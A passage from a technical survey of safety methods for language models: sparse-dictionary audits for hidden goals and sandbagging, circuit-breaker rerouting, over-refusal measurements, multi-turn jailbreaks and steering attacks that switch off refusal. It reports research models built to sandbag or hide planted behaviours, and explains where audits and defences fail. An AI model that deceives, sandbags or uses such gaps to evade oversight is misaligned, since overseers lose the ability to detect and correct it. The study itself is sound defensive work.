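where wᵢ, tᵢ and b are learned and f replaces any value below a threshold with zero, so no strength is negative. Each latent is therefore a linear probe with a cutoff. The decoder adds up the active directions:

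ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant vector, and each dᵢ is a learned direction, usually of length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(number of active latents).

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each active latent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) also describes the TopK design, which needs no such penalty because it keeps only the K largest activations.

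In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, 8 or 16 times the number of coordinates in the activation, with 64 to 256 active at a time.

The penalty λ on each active latent determines which concepts the code includes. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to the activation, and no other latent overlaps with it. Activating a latent for it reduces the squared reconstruction error by a² and adds λ to the loss, so the total loss falls only if a² > λ. The dictionary can therefore omit a concept that the model encodes faintly, even if the model relies on it. Older designs instead penalize the sum of the latents' strengths, which makes the best strength a − λ/2, so the dictionary understates every concept. Newer designs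 understate concepts less, but Engels and colleagues still found reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations.

The latents come unlabeled, so researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a latent is most active, ask for an explanation, and check whether it predicts the latent's activity on new texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn against averaging these scores over all latents. A dictionary could score well because it has thousands of latents for particular word pairs, even if a few uninterpretable latents, active on almost every token, account for most of the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

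### What auditors do with the latents

The simplest way to audit a model with a sparse dictionary is to run a prompt through the model and list the active latents with their names. If a request to fix some code activates a latent labelled "concealment", the auditor has a lead to investigate. An auditor can also search the names for suspicious themes and look at the texts that activate those latents, or compare a model before and after training to see which latents have become more active.

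The comparison usually relies on a dictionary from the original model, because training a new one takes substantial resources. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a "blue team" of auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The team didn't use dictionaries during the game because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Afterwards, the researchers applied Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to Cedar and Oak, two sandbagging models fine-tuned from that model.

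They found latents that could count as weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors or withholding its true performance, and thought the blue team might have taken these latents as evidence of sandbagging. But the researchers remained "largely divided" on how useful dictionaries would have been during the game.

The disagreement is understandable. The researchers already knew that both models were sandbagging, which makes it much easier to pick the relevant latents out of tens of thousands. A latent for mistakes might also be active only because the text contains mistakes, so a fair test would include a model that makes similar mistakes because it lacks the ability to do better. Finally, a dictionary trained on the original model cannot have learned a direction that fine-tuning created.

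### The strongest linear claim

Auditing a model with a sparse dictionary assumes that every activation equals the decoder's sum plus a small error e, where b and the directions are the same for every input and only a few strengths are above zero. This sum claim is the strongest linear assumption behind any of the methods, because it must hold for every concept that might matter, including those nobody has thought of.

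The audit also depends on the claim that feature strengths can be read linearly, because the encoder estimates each strength from a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function, as an encoder does, doesn't remove the need for the extra dimensions that linear reading requires. So a dictionary could contain all the right directions, and its encoder could still incorrectly identify which ones are active.

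An auditor who names the latents also assumes that each direction means the same thing in every context. Lampinen and colleagues found that a "factuality" direction can reverse during a conversation, and they point out that this conflicts with the assumption. A latent named "true statement" from short texts could mean something else fifty turns into a chat.

### How a curved concept splits

Suppose the values of a concept lie on a circle of radius 1, roughly as the days of the week do, and a dictionary covers the circle with k evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. For an activation at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that direction is cos φ, which leaves an error of length sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where φ = π/k.

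| Latents on the circle | Worst error, relative to the radius | Average share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.3% |

With 32 latents, the dictionary scores very well on the usual measure, but no latent represents the concept. Each one corresponds to an approximate position on the circle.

The splitting comes from the penalty on active latents. The geometry doesn't require it, since three directions 120 degrees apart could reconstruct every point exactly if two were active at once. The average loss is λ + 0.0032 for 32 latents with one active and 2λ for three latents with two active, so the split version has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.0032. It uses more of the dictionary, but a wide dictionary has spare latents.

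Bhalla and colleagues looked for this in language models. They call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole curve, shattering when separate latents cover separate stretches, and dilution when many overlapping latents each contribute a little to the whole curve. They first ran tests on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Capture was best when about four latents were active, while fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

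For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, one study added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The explained share levelled off only after the group had far more latents than the number of dimensions occupied by the curve that the concept's activations form. This indicates dilution, meaning that the dictionaries spread a concept over many latents. In the case of years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. All the dictionaries explained at least 85% of the variation in the activations, so reconstructing activations accurately doesn't guarantee a recognisable latent for each concept.

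If the model treats the days of the week as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, seven latents describe them well. Splitting causes more trouble for a safety concept that comes in degrees. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested varied along a curve, an auditor might find one latent for mild doubt and another for near certainty, and would miss the rest by tracking only one. Bhalla and colleagues also expect steering with a single such latent to work badly, because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

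### What a dictionary makes of the product code

In the product code, h = (c, yc), each text lies at one of the four corners of a square. The obvious dictionary has one latent per corner and reconstructs every activation exactly with one active latent. If c records whether the text is a question, an auditor would name the latents "harmful question", "harmful statement", "harmless question" and "harmless statement", and no single latent would represent "harmful".

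Another dictionary with two latents starts from the constant (−1, −1) and adds (2, 0) when c = 1 and (0, 2) when yc = 1. It also makes no error and has one active latent on average, so the loss does not favor either dictionary. The auditor would find one latent for questions and a second, very hard to name, that is active on harmful questions and harmless statements.

A wider dictionary can't fix this. If each latent has its own threshold, a latent active on exactly the harmful texts would define a line separating the classes, and no such line exists. In a TopK dictionary, whether a latent is active also depends on the activations of the other latents, so one latent could in principle be active on both harmful corners. But these corners are opposite each other, and a single direction with a positive strength can't reconstruct both, so training would not favor such a latent.

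The four-corner dictionary does have one advantage over a linear probe. Adding the strengths of the two harmful latents separates the classes perfectly, while a linear probe on the original activation does no better than chance, because the encoder's thresholds supply the nonlinearity the probe lacks. An auditor who thought of combining the two latents would have found the concept.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

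Some information never reaches the latents because it is in the error e. If a dictionary had learned every concept but one, the error would be that concept's contribution. A linear function of the activation could then predict the error, provided the concept was linearly readable. Engels and colleagues used this idea to sort the errors of 329 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

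The function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. This share fell as the dictionaries got wider, as we would expect if the predictable error consists of directions that the smaller dictionaries hadn't yet learned. But in the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the remaining, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the width grew by orders of magnitude. In some other layers it shrank a little.

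Nonlinear error may come from the encoder rather than from nonlinear concepts, because the encoder is itself nonlinear and its mistakes could look the same. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for a good combination of latents for each activation. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

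They also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This fits their view that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered directions, but the differences are small, and a sparse sum could still describe 41% of the variation in the nonlinear part.

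Split circles don't explain the constant error very well either. With eight latents on a circle, a linear function would predict only 5% of the error, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear. But with 32 latents the error would be about sixteen times smaller, whereas the measured nonlinear error doesn't shrink as dictionaries get wider. Wider dictionaries may use their extra latents for other concepts instead of the circle, or the error may have a different source.

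The model uses the part of its activations that a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct. When Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions, its predictions got worse. They split the error into a part that can be predicted linearly from the activations and a remainder, and adding back either one restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly struggle on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a wider dictionary may not help much if the tokens that matter to an audit have large errors.

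### Dictionaries against plain probes

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse dictionaries help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe that used only a few dictionary latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns. They trained both probes on about 4,000 prompts, including harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. To test generalisation, they used other datasets and new jailbreaks.

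The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like the training set and 0.999 on the hard test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the hard test, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The first dictionaries had not been trained on real chat conversations, and further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap.

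Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructions to test whether the information had survived. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on prompts like the training set, but on the hard test it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the retrained one. An auditor who checked only prompts like the training set would miss most of this loss.

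A linear probe succeeded almost perfectly, so a nonlinear code can't be the reason the dictionary did badly. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts rather than a basic one for the model, or that the dictionary may lack some of the directions that make it up. If harmful intent is a mixture, the sum claim could be true and the dictionary could have worked as intended without giving the auditor a latent for harmful intent.

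In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match dictionaries at spotting irrelevant correlations and poor-quality data. They add in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that a low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Smith and colleagues report that the paper's dictionary probes beat the baselines only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong. They also mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than dictionary probes at detecting deception.

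We can also start from a direction known to change behaviour and check whether any latent in the dictionary matches it. In Shukla's tests, one almost never did. Vectors computed directly from activations, instead of by gradient training, did seem to match some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. So if an auditor compares a model before and after fine-tuning by breaking down the average change in activations, the top-ranked latents may describe changes in punctuation and layout even when a new goal is part of the change.

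Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests mostly use known concepts, where a supervised probe has an obvious advantage, and that dictionaries are much better suited to finding concepts nobody knew to look for. For example, one of the best latents Smith and colleagues found for separating their harmful prompts from harmless ones detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data also improved the linear probes they were comparing against, so the comparison was a little unfair to dictionaries.

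The argument is a good reason to keep dictionaries for exploration, but Kantamneni and colleagues weaken it. They found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. However, fitting a probe requires a labelled dataset, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have. The dictionary's advantage is more plausible in that kind of audit, but a concept missing from the dictionary would also be hardest to notice there.

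### Wider dictionaries, other designs and groups of latents

One response to these problems is to train a larger dictionary, which helps with concepts too rare to get a latent in a smaller one. A concept that occurs in one token in a million appears only about 500 times in the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used, so a latent for it barely lowers the average loss. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which whether a dictionary learned a concept, such as a city or a food, depended predictably on how often the concept occurred. Training on text that resembles the audited behaviour may be more efficient than adding width, and the gains from chat data in the DeepMind experiments support this. Extra width also splits curved concepts further and leaves most of the nonlinear error in place.

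A different dictionary design can fix other faults, such as feature absorption, which occurs even when the encoding is perfectly linear. Suppose that "harmful" adds the vector u, "explosives" adds v, and every text about explosives is harmful. For these texts, a single latent along u + v reconstructs the activations as well as two separate latents would, and its sparsity penalty is lower by λ. The "harmful" latent then doesn't activate on texts about explosives, although it activates on all other harmful texts, and its name doesn't indicate the exception.

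Smith and colleagues regard the Matryoshka design, which encourages a hierarchy of general and specific latents, as a promising step toward reducing absorption. Bhalla and colleagues tested it and four other designs on curved concepts, but they report dilution as an average over all five, so their result doesn't show how the designs compare.

Bhalla and colleagues favour interpreting latents in groups. They fitted an Ising model, a statistical model of which latents are active together. It gives each latent a base rate and each pair a coupling, which is positive if the two occur together more often than the base rates and the other latents predict, and negative if they do so less often. Latents that jointly span a curve have positive couplings, while latents that each cover a different part of it have strong negative ones. A group with strong couplings of either sign suggests a single underlying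 concept. Similarity between decoder directions is a less reliable way to find these groups, because latents for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and it found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurement that the researchers hadn't known about. But they compared ways of grouping on only three concepts with three latents each, and they call the approach an unreliable workaround because latents with mixed meanings make the couplings less clear.

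Grouping the latents would help less with the product code. In the four-corner dictionary, exactly one latent is active at a time, so no two are ever active together. The method would therefore put all four in one group without showing that two of them mean "harmful". The auditor would still have to recognise the concept from the latents' names, which is easy with one context and two values but could be very difficult with dozens of contexts.

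### How an auditor notices a missing concept

For a concept with labelled examples, the auditor can fit a linear and a nonlinear probe to the original activations, the reconstructions and the errors. If a probe works on the activations but not on the reconstructions, the dictionary has dropped the concept. If it works on both but no latent matches the concept, the concept is probably split over several latents or mixed into others. Another sign of splitting is a long list of latents that have narrow, similar names and are never active together. The test prompts should include unfamiliar ones, because the DeepMind reconstructions lost information on those.

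Without labels, the auditor can replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions while the model runs. If a suspicious behaviour disappears and ordinary ability survives, the behaviour depends on something in the reconstruction error, and searching the latents would not have explained it. Measuring this error separately on the prompts under investigation also helps, because a low average error can hide a poor fit on a few unusual texts.

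Auditors can also check a dictionary by training a second one from a different random starting point. Bhalla and colleagues explain that a curve can be divided among latents in many ways that are about equally good, so the latents for a curved concept can change between runs even if both dictionaries are accurate. A latent that appears in only one run may belong to such a curve, so the auditor should look at its neighbours before naming it.

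The most direct test is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the search finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes building such models by fine-tuning them on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on documents that describe it. These models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit, and simple interpretability techniques have exposed the training data of some models trained on documents. Finding a planted goal is therefore weaker evidence that the search would find a goal that arose in some other way.

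How much an empty search should reassure an auditor depends on how likely the dictionary is to have a recognisable latent for a concept that the model does have. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the dictionary would reveal such a goal 90% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability to 2.4%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data whose features were all known. At that rate, an empty search lowers the probability from 20% to 18.5%. The rate for safety-relevant concepts in real models could be much higher, especially for common ones, but it can't be measured for a concept nobody has thought of.

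## Rerouting harmful representations

Rerouting starts from examples of content that a developer already wants to block, such as instructions for making a weapon, whereas an auditor with a sparse dictionary looks for concepts that nobody has named. Training then moves the model's activations on the harmful content away from their original directions. This depends on the looser removal claim from the first section, and it also requires harmful activations to differ enough from harmless ones that training can move them without disturbing the rest.

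### Training with two sets of examples

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their harmful set contained harmful requests and answers that a language model without safety training had written. Their retain set contained ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so they also added refusals to its retain set to protect this behaviour. In the harmful set, they sometimes deleted the request and kept only the answer, because the activations would otherwise reflect refusal more than harmful content.

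They left the original weights fixed and trained a low-rank adapter, which changes a weight matrix W to W + BA. The matrix A compresses the input to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full size. They put adapters in every linear layer of the model's layers 0 to 20 and measured the effect at layers 10 and 20. If h is the original activation and h′ the new one, the two losses are

harmful set: max(0, cos(h, h′))

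retain set: |h − h′|

The first loss is zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and the maximum keeps training from pushing it toward the opposite direction. The second loss keeps harmless activations where they were. At step t of T, the total is α(1 − t/2T) times the harmful loss plus α(t/2T) times the retain loss. For Llama-3, with α = 10 and T = 150, the weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5, so training first focuses on changing the harmful activations and gives more weight to preserving the harmless ones as it goes on. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

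The deployed model processes every token with the same adapted weights and has no alarm threshold. On harmful text, its activations drift away from their usual directions, and it typically refuses or writes something incoherent. The rerouting loss contains no linear classifier, unlike a loss based on a probe's score.

Rerouting grew out of RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published earlier in 2024 as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. RMU minimises |h′ − cu|² on the text to forget, where u is a fixed random unit vector and c is a constant, plus a retain loss. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that scales the target to the length of the original activation, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) mentions one that uses a refusal vector as the target. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the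 most widely used unlearning methods, but points out that it collapses the activations for all the forgotten text to a single point, although less drastic changes could also remove the information. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss on their task, training failed to converge. Using a new random target at each step worked, but the cosine loss was more stable.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, for plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The average fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though the training used none of these attacks. A version of Mistral that earlier work had trained against one specific attack averaged 31.7%. Scores on a test of conversational ability fell by less than 1%.

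They also compared rerouting with a probe monitor trained on the same two sets. The probe scored every token of an answer and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if any token's score passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitored model refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted one (3.4% to 3.6% for Mistral and 6.2% for Llama). The table gives the average attack success rate over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

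| | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural network as the probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouted model | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The linear probe blocked about three quarters of the successful attacks, so most of this harmful content was linearly readable. The neural network let through about a quarter fewer than the linear probe, which may mean that part of the content is encoded nonlinearly or only that a larger probe handles unfamiliar text better. The probes read just one layer and raised an alarm on a single high-scoring token, and the Gemini experiments showed that such choices matter a lot. On the other hand, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in this test knew nothing about the probe and didn't optimise against it. A gap of three to eight points doesn't support a strong conclusion.

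When Zou and colleagues trained on one of six categories of harm at a time, rerouting had a strong effect within that category and a weaker effect on the others. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category would matter much less if all harmful text shared one direction and the adapter simply moved that direction.

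### What has to be separable

To reroute harmful activations without changing any harmless ones, a linear adapter needs each harmful activation to have a component outside the span of the harmless ones (the set of all their weighted sums). This is because a linear map that leaves every harmless activation fixed also leaves everything in their span fixed. A linear probe has a different requirement, a hyperplane with harmful activations on one side and harmless ones on the other.

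The product code, with an unused third coordinate added, shows how far apart the two conditions are. Let the harmful activations be (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and the harmless ones (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). As in two dimensions, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Now take the map

h′ = h + ½(h₁ + h₂)·(−1, −1, 1).

This change has rank one, the lowest rank a low-rank adapter can use. For harmless activations, h₁ + h₂ is zero, so they don't move. The harmful activations move to (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), perpendicular to their old positions. Both losses are zero, even though a linear probe can't separate harmful from harmless activations before or after the change.

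RMU can't do the same here, because it uses the same target for both harmful points, and a linear map sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs. The best linear compromise sends both points to zero.

Linear rerouting can fail even when a linear probe works, as when a harmful activation is a scaled copy of a harmless one. Suppose the harmless activation is (1, 0, 0) and the harmful one is (2, 0, 0). A probe with its threshold at 1.5 separates them perfectly, but any linear map that leaves (1, 0, 0) unchanged also leaves (2, 0, 0) unchanged, so the cosine between the harmful activation before and after rerouting stays at 1. If the first coordinate were 1 for every harmless text, adding a coordinate that equals 1 for all texts would help, because the map could use it as a constant. It wouldn't help if the first coordinate were 0.5 for some harmless texts and 1 for others, because the harmful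 activation would then be a linear combination of harmless ones. Activations could plausibly follow this pattern when harm is a matter of degree, where a dangerous answer has more of the same technical detail as a harmless one.

Real cases probably lie in between, with a small but nonzero harmful component. Suppose a harmful activation has length 10, and its component outside the harmless span has length 1. The adapter has to leave the rest of the activation alone, and if the rest varies from text to text, a fixed vector can't cancel it either. To lower the cosine with the original activation to 0.1 by adding something in a new direction, the adapter has to turn the component of length 1 into a vector of length 100. A harmless question about a sensitive subject might have a component of length 0.1. The adapter then adds a vector of length 10, which is as long as the whole activation, and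 the cosine falls to about 0.7. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would have let this question pass, but a linear map has no threshold and multiplies small components by the same factor as large ones.

Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer once rerouting took effect, though they hadn't trained the models to do this. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, also saw activations grow under cosine losses, and point out that a model can satisfy such a loss by adding a large random vector without removing anything.

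This argument covers a single linear map, but a real rerouted model has adapters in 21 layers with nonlinear units between them. An early layer could compute whether the strength exceeds 1.5, and a later adapter could move only the activations where it does, so rerouting a scaled copy may be possible in practice. The nonlinear layers could also make things worse, for example by turning a small change in a harmless activation into a large one.

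This argument could be tested by finding the directions in which harmless activations vary most, removing them from all activations at the rerouted layer, and comparing how much remains of the activations for harmful text and for harmless text on sensitive subjects. Only directions with a lot of harmless variation should be removed, because thousands of harmless examples span the whole space and removing every direction would leave nothing to compare. If this comparison predicted side effects across layers and models better than a linear probe's AUROC does, the argument would have some support.

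### Over-refusal

If a rerouted model refuses harmless requests, training has moved harmless activations too. Zou and colleagues checked for such refusals with 500 ordinary requests from real users. After rerouting, Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%, but remained low.

Ordinary requests are an easy test because few of them come close to harmful subjects. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) used four sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. It also added multi-turn conversations to the harmful set. The table shows the success rate of one kind of multi-turn attack and the average refusal rate over the four harmless sets. The last column is the paper's own method, described below.

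| Model | Measure | Original | Rerouted | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Attack success | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 9% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 8% | 31% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | Attack success | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| | Harmless requests refused | 12% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Attack success | 71.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
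| | Harmless requests refused | 5% | 48% | 8% |

Rerouting barely changed the models' scores in general knowledge, maths and coding, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the over-refusal. It also makes a low attack success rate misleading, since a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Lu and colleagues plotted the activations of harmful and borderline harmless examples after rerouting and found many of the harmless ones mixed in with the harmful ones.

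Rerouting failed in a different way on two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. The attack success rate fell only from 83.5% to 77.5% on one and from 79.0% to 54.0% on the other, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most a few points. We would expect more of these refusals if the harmful and harmless activations had been hard to tell apart, so the training probably had too little effect. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have a different representation space, but poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

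### Harm that builds up over a conversation

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks harmful alone. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where they reported that attacks on the rerouted Llama-3 succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that an automated multi-turn attack on the same model succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. A language model judged whether these attempts succeeded, and its judgements didn't always match Bullwinkel and colleagues' own definition of success, so they studied five attacks that they had carried out and checked by hand.

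Small neural networks were trained as probes to tell the harmful set from the retain set by the activations of the answer's tokens. On new single-turn examples, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the original model and 99.9% for the rerouted one. The probes were then tested on the harmful final answer from each attack. They classed most of the answer's tokens as harmless when the input included the whole conversation, but usually classed far more of them as harmful when it included only the last exchange. The answer's words were the same in both cases, so the change came from the context. Near-perfect separation on the training distribution therefore didn't mean that the rerouted region covered harmful text in general.

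Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to find the opposite. They tested three kinds of multi-turn attack on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as the conversations went on. The effect was clearest in the middle and later layers, and weaker when they removed the earlier turns. They conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harmfulness.

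Bullwinkel and colleagues read the tokens of the model's answer with probes trained on single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez read the end of the user's message. Their best directions were differences of means computed from whole conversations, and directions from single prompts were less reliable. Directions from different kinds of attack had low to moderate cosine similarity and transferred unevenly. So harmfulness may be linearly readable throughout a conversation, but along directions that single-turn examples don't reveal. Later turns may also be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez note, which would make separation easier without any change in how the model encodes harm.

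Training on single exchanges does not push an adapter to move activations along those other directions. In the toy example, if a conversation produced the harmful activation (1, −1, 0, 1), with a new fourth coordinate, the map above would not move it. A linear map that also moved it would be easy to find, but only with examples from conversations.

Husieva and Alvarez compared the harmfulness directions with the difference between successful and failed attacks, which they use as a stand-in for refusal, and found only weak alignment. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Rerouting is appealing partly because it acts on the activations behind the harmful text and doesn't depend on the model refusing.

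When rerouting fails in multi-turn conversations, refitting probes on conversations at the rerouted layers can help identify the right fix. If a linear probe can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, the obvious fix is more varied training data. If only a nonlinear probe can, it makes sense to apply the rerouting loss at later layers too, so that the network has more nonlinear layers in which to compute the distinction.

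### Sharpening the boundary

Adding harmful conversations to the training data has a downside, which Lu and colleagues measured by adding one component at a time to Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 8% |
| Rerouting on single-turn harmful examples | 63.0% | 12% |
| Adding harmful conversations | 15.5% | 31% |
| Adding borderline harmless examples to the retain set | 15.5% | 19% |
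| Adding a separation loss | 17.5% | 12% |

The borderline examples were requests on sensitive subjects with safe, helpful answers. They helped a lot on the two test sets that, like the training examples, were written by a language model, and much less on the two written by people. Adding more of them made the model easier to attack. The separation loss is max(0, cos(r′, b)), where r′ is the new activation on a refusal and b is the original activation on a borderline harmless exchange. It targets refusals because most rerouted activations end up near them, so pushing refusals away from borderline text opens a gap. The loss almost removed the extra refusals but raised attack success by two points.

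This result supports the idea that harmless activations interfered, but it doesn't show whether harmful and harmless activations were inseparable in the original model. The separation loss changes the model's activations, so it may have created the distinction.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem at run time by adding a vector Δh to each activation h. The matrix Δ should give zero for harmless activations and a fixed refusal vector r for harmful ones. To get the zeros, the method restricts Δ to the null space of a sample of harmless activations, meaning the directions in which these have no component. Within that restriction, it chooses Δ by regularised least squares, which has an exact formula. This turns the span condition into an algorithm. *PatchBench* (2026) notes that the added vector is guaranteed to vanish only for harmless prompts whose activations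 lie in the span of the sample, so a new kind of harmless prompt has no such protection.

Sheng and colleagues report more refusals under a range of jailbreaks than earlier steering methods achieved, while largely preserving general ability. But their method would fail on the product code, because a matrix that sends (1, 1, 0) to r also sends (−1, −1, 0) to −r, which would push half of the harmful texts away from refusal. Rerouting only trains the new activation to be perpendicular to the original, so the sign makes no difference to its loss.

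Sondej and Yang apply a similar idea to unlearning. They found that training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France disrupted its recall of Spain's capital 84% as strongly, because most of the activation concerned capitals and sentence structure in general. They therefore identify 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions that are shared across many texts. They project these out before computing each weight update, so that only what is specific to the unwanted fact affects the weights.

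They then tried to restore Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of biological and cyber weapons by fine-tuning it on other facts from the same field. After this fine-tuning, their method still lowered accuracy by more than 30 times as much as rerouting did, and it raised the loss on ordinary text only one-thirtieth as much. They allowed the loss to rise by 3% for rerouting but by only 0.1% for their own method, because no older method lowered accuracy by more than one point under the 0.1% limit. The test covers isolated facts, so it doesn't show how the method would affect jailbreaks or over-refusal.

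Later work on unlearning also supports avoiding changes to the directions with the most variation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that ordinary RMU mostly changes these dominant directions, and that further fine-tuning easily reverses the changes. It proposes computing the RMU loss only on the minor directions. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that updates confined to low-variance directions removed more knowledge and left less for an attacker to recover. One exception was Qwen3.5-9B on a set of harmful conversations, where updates to high-variance directions seemed to remove more at first, but the removed knowledge was easier to recover. The toy argument would also favour low-variance directions, because the harmless span is thinnest there.

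### When separation helps the attacker

Clear separation also makes it easier to find a direction that switches refusal off, and anyone with an open model's weights can use it. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) calls this the "Paradox of Linear Separability" and argues that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks that steer activations because they represent abstract concepts more linearly.

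Their measurements concern emotion, because the smallest models they studied have no safety-trained version. They ran texts with positive and negative emotion through models of different sizes. In the last layer, the two groups formed distinct clusters in models with more than 3,000 coordinates per activation and overlapped in smaller ones. Linear probes also did better on new texts in models with more than about 2,000 coordinates. Models with more coordinates usually also have more layers and training data, so the number of coordinates may not be the cause.

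Teo and colleagues support the claim with a bound on how well linear functions with weights of limited size can fit random labels. The bound grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, D, and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. This is a weak argument for the paradox because a classifier that fits random labels more easily is more likely to overfit, and the bound does not show whether a model with more coordinates has a cleaner direction for safety.

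The defence experiments are more direct. Llama 2 7B Chat normally refused 97% of harmful requests, but only 3% after an attack that added a vector to its activations. Extra refusal training raised refusals under attack to 66%. Combining that training with a random projection to fewer dimensions in one attention head per layer raised them to 94%, but the projected model failed on many database, summarisation and school maths tasks. A milder version, which passes the activations through a narrower layer at one point in the network, preserved these abilities better. With it, Llama refused 95% of harmful requests under attack, but Qwen2 7B refused only 23%.

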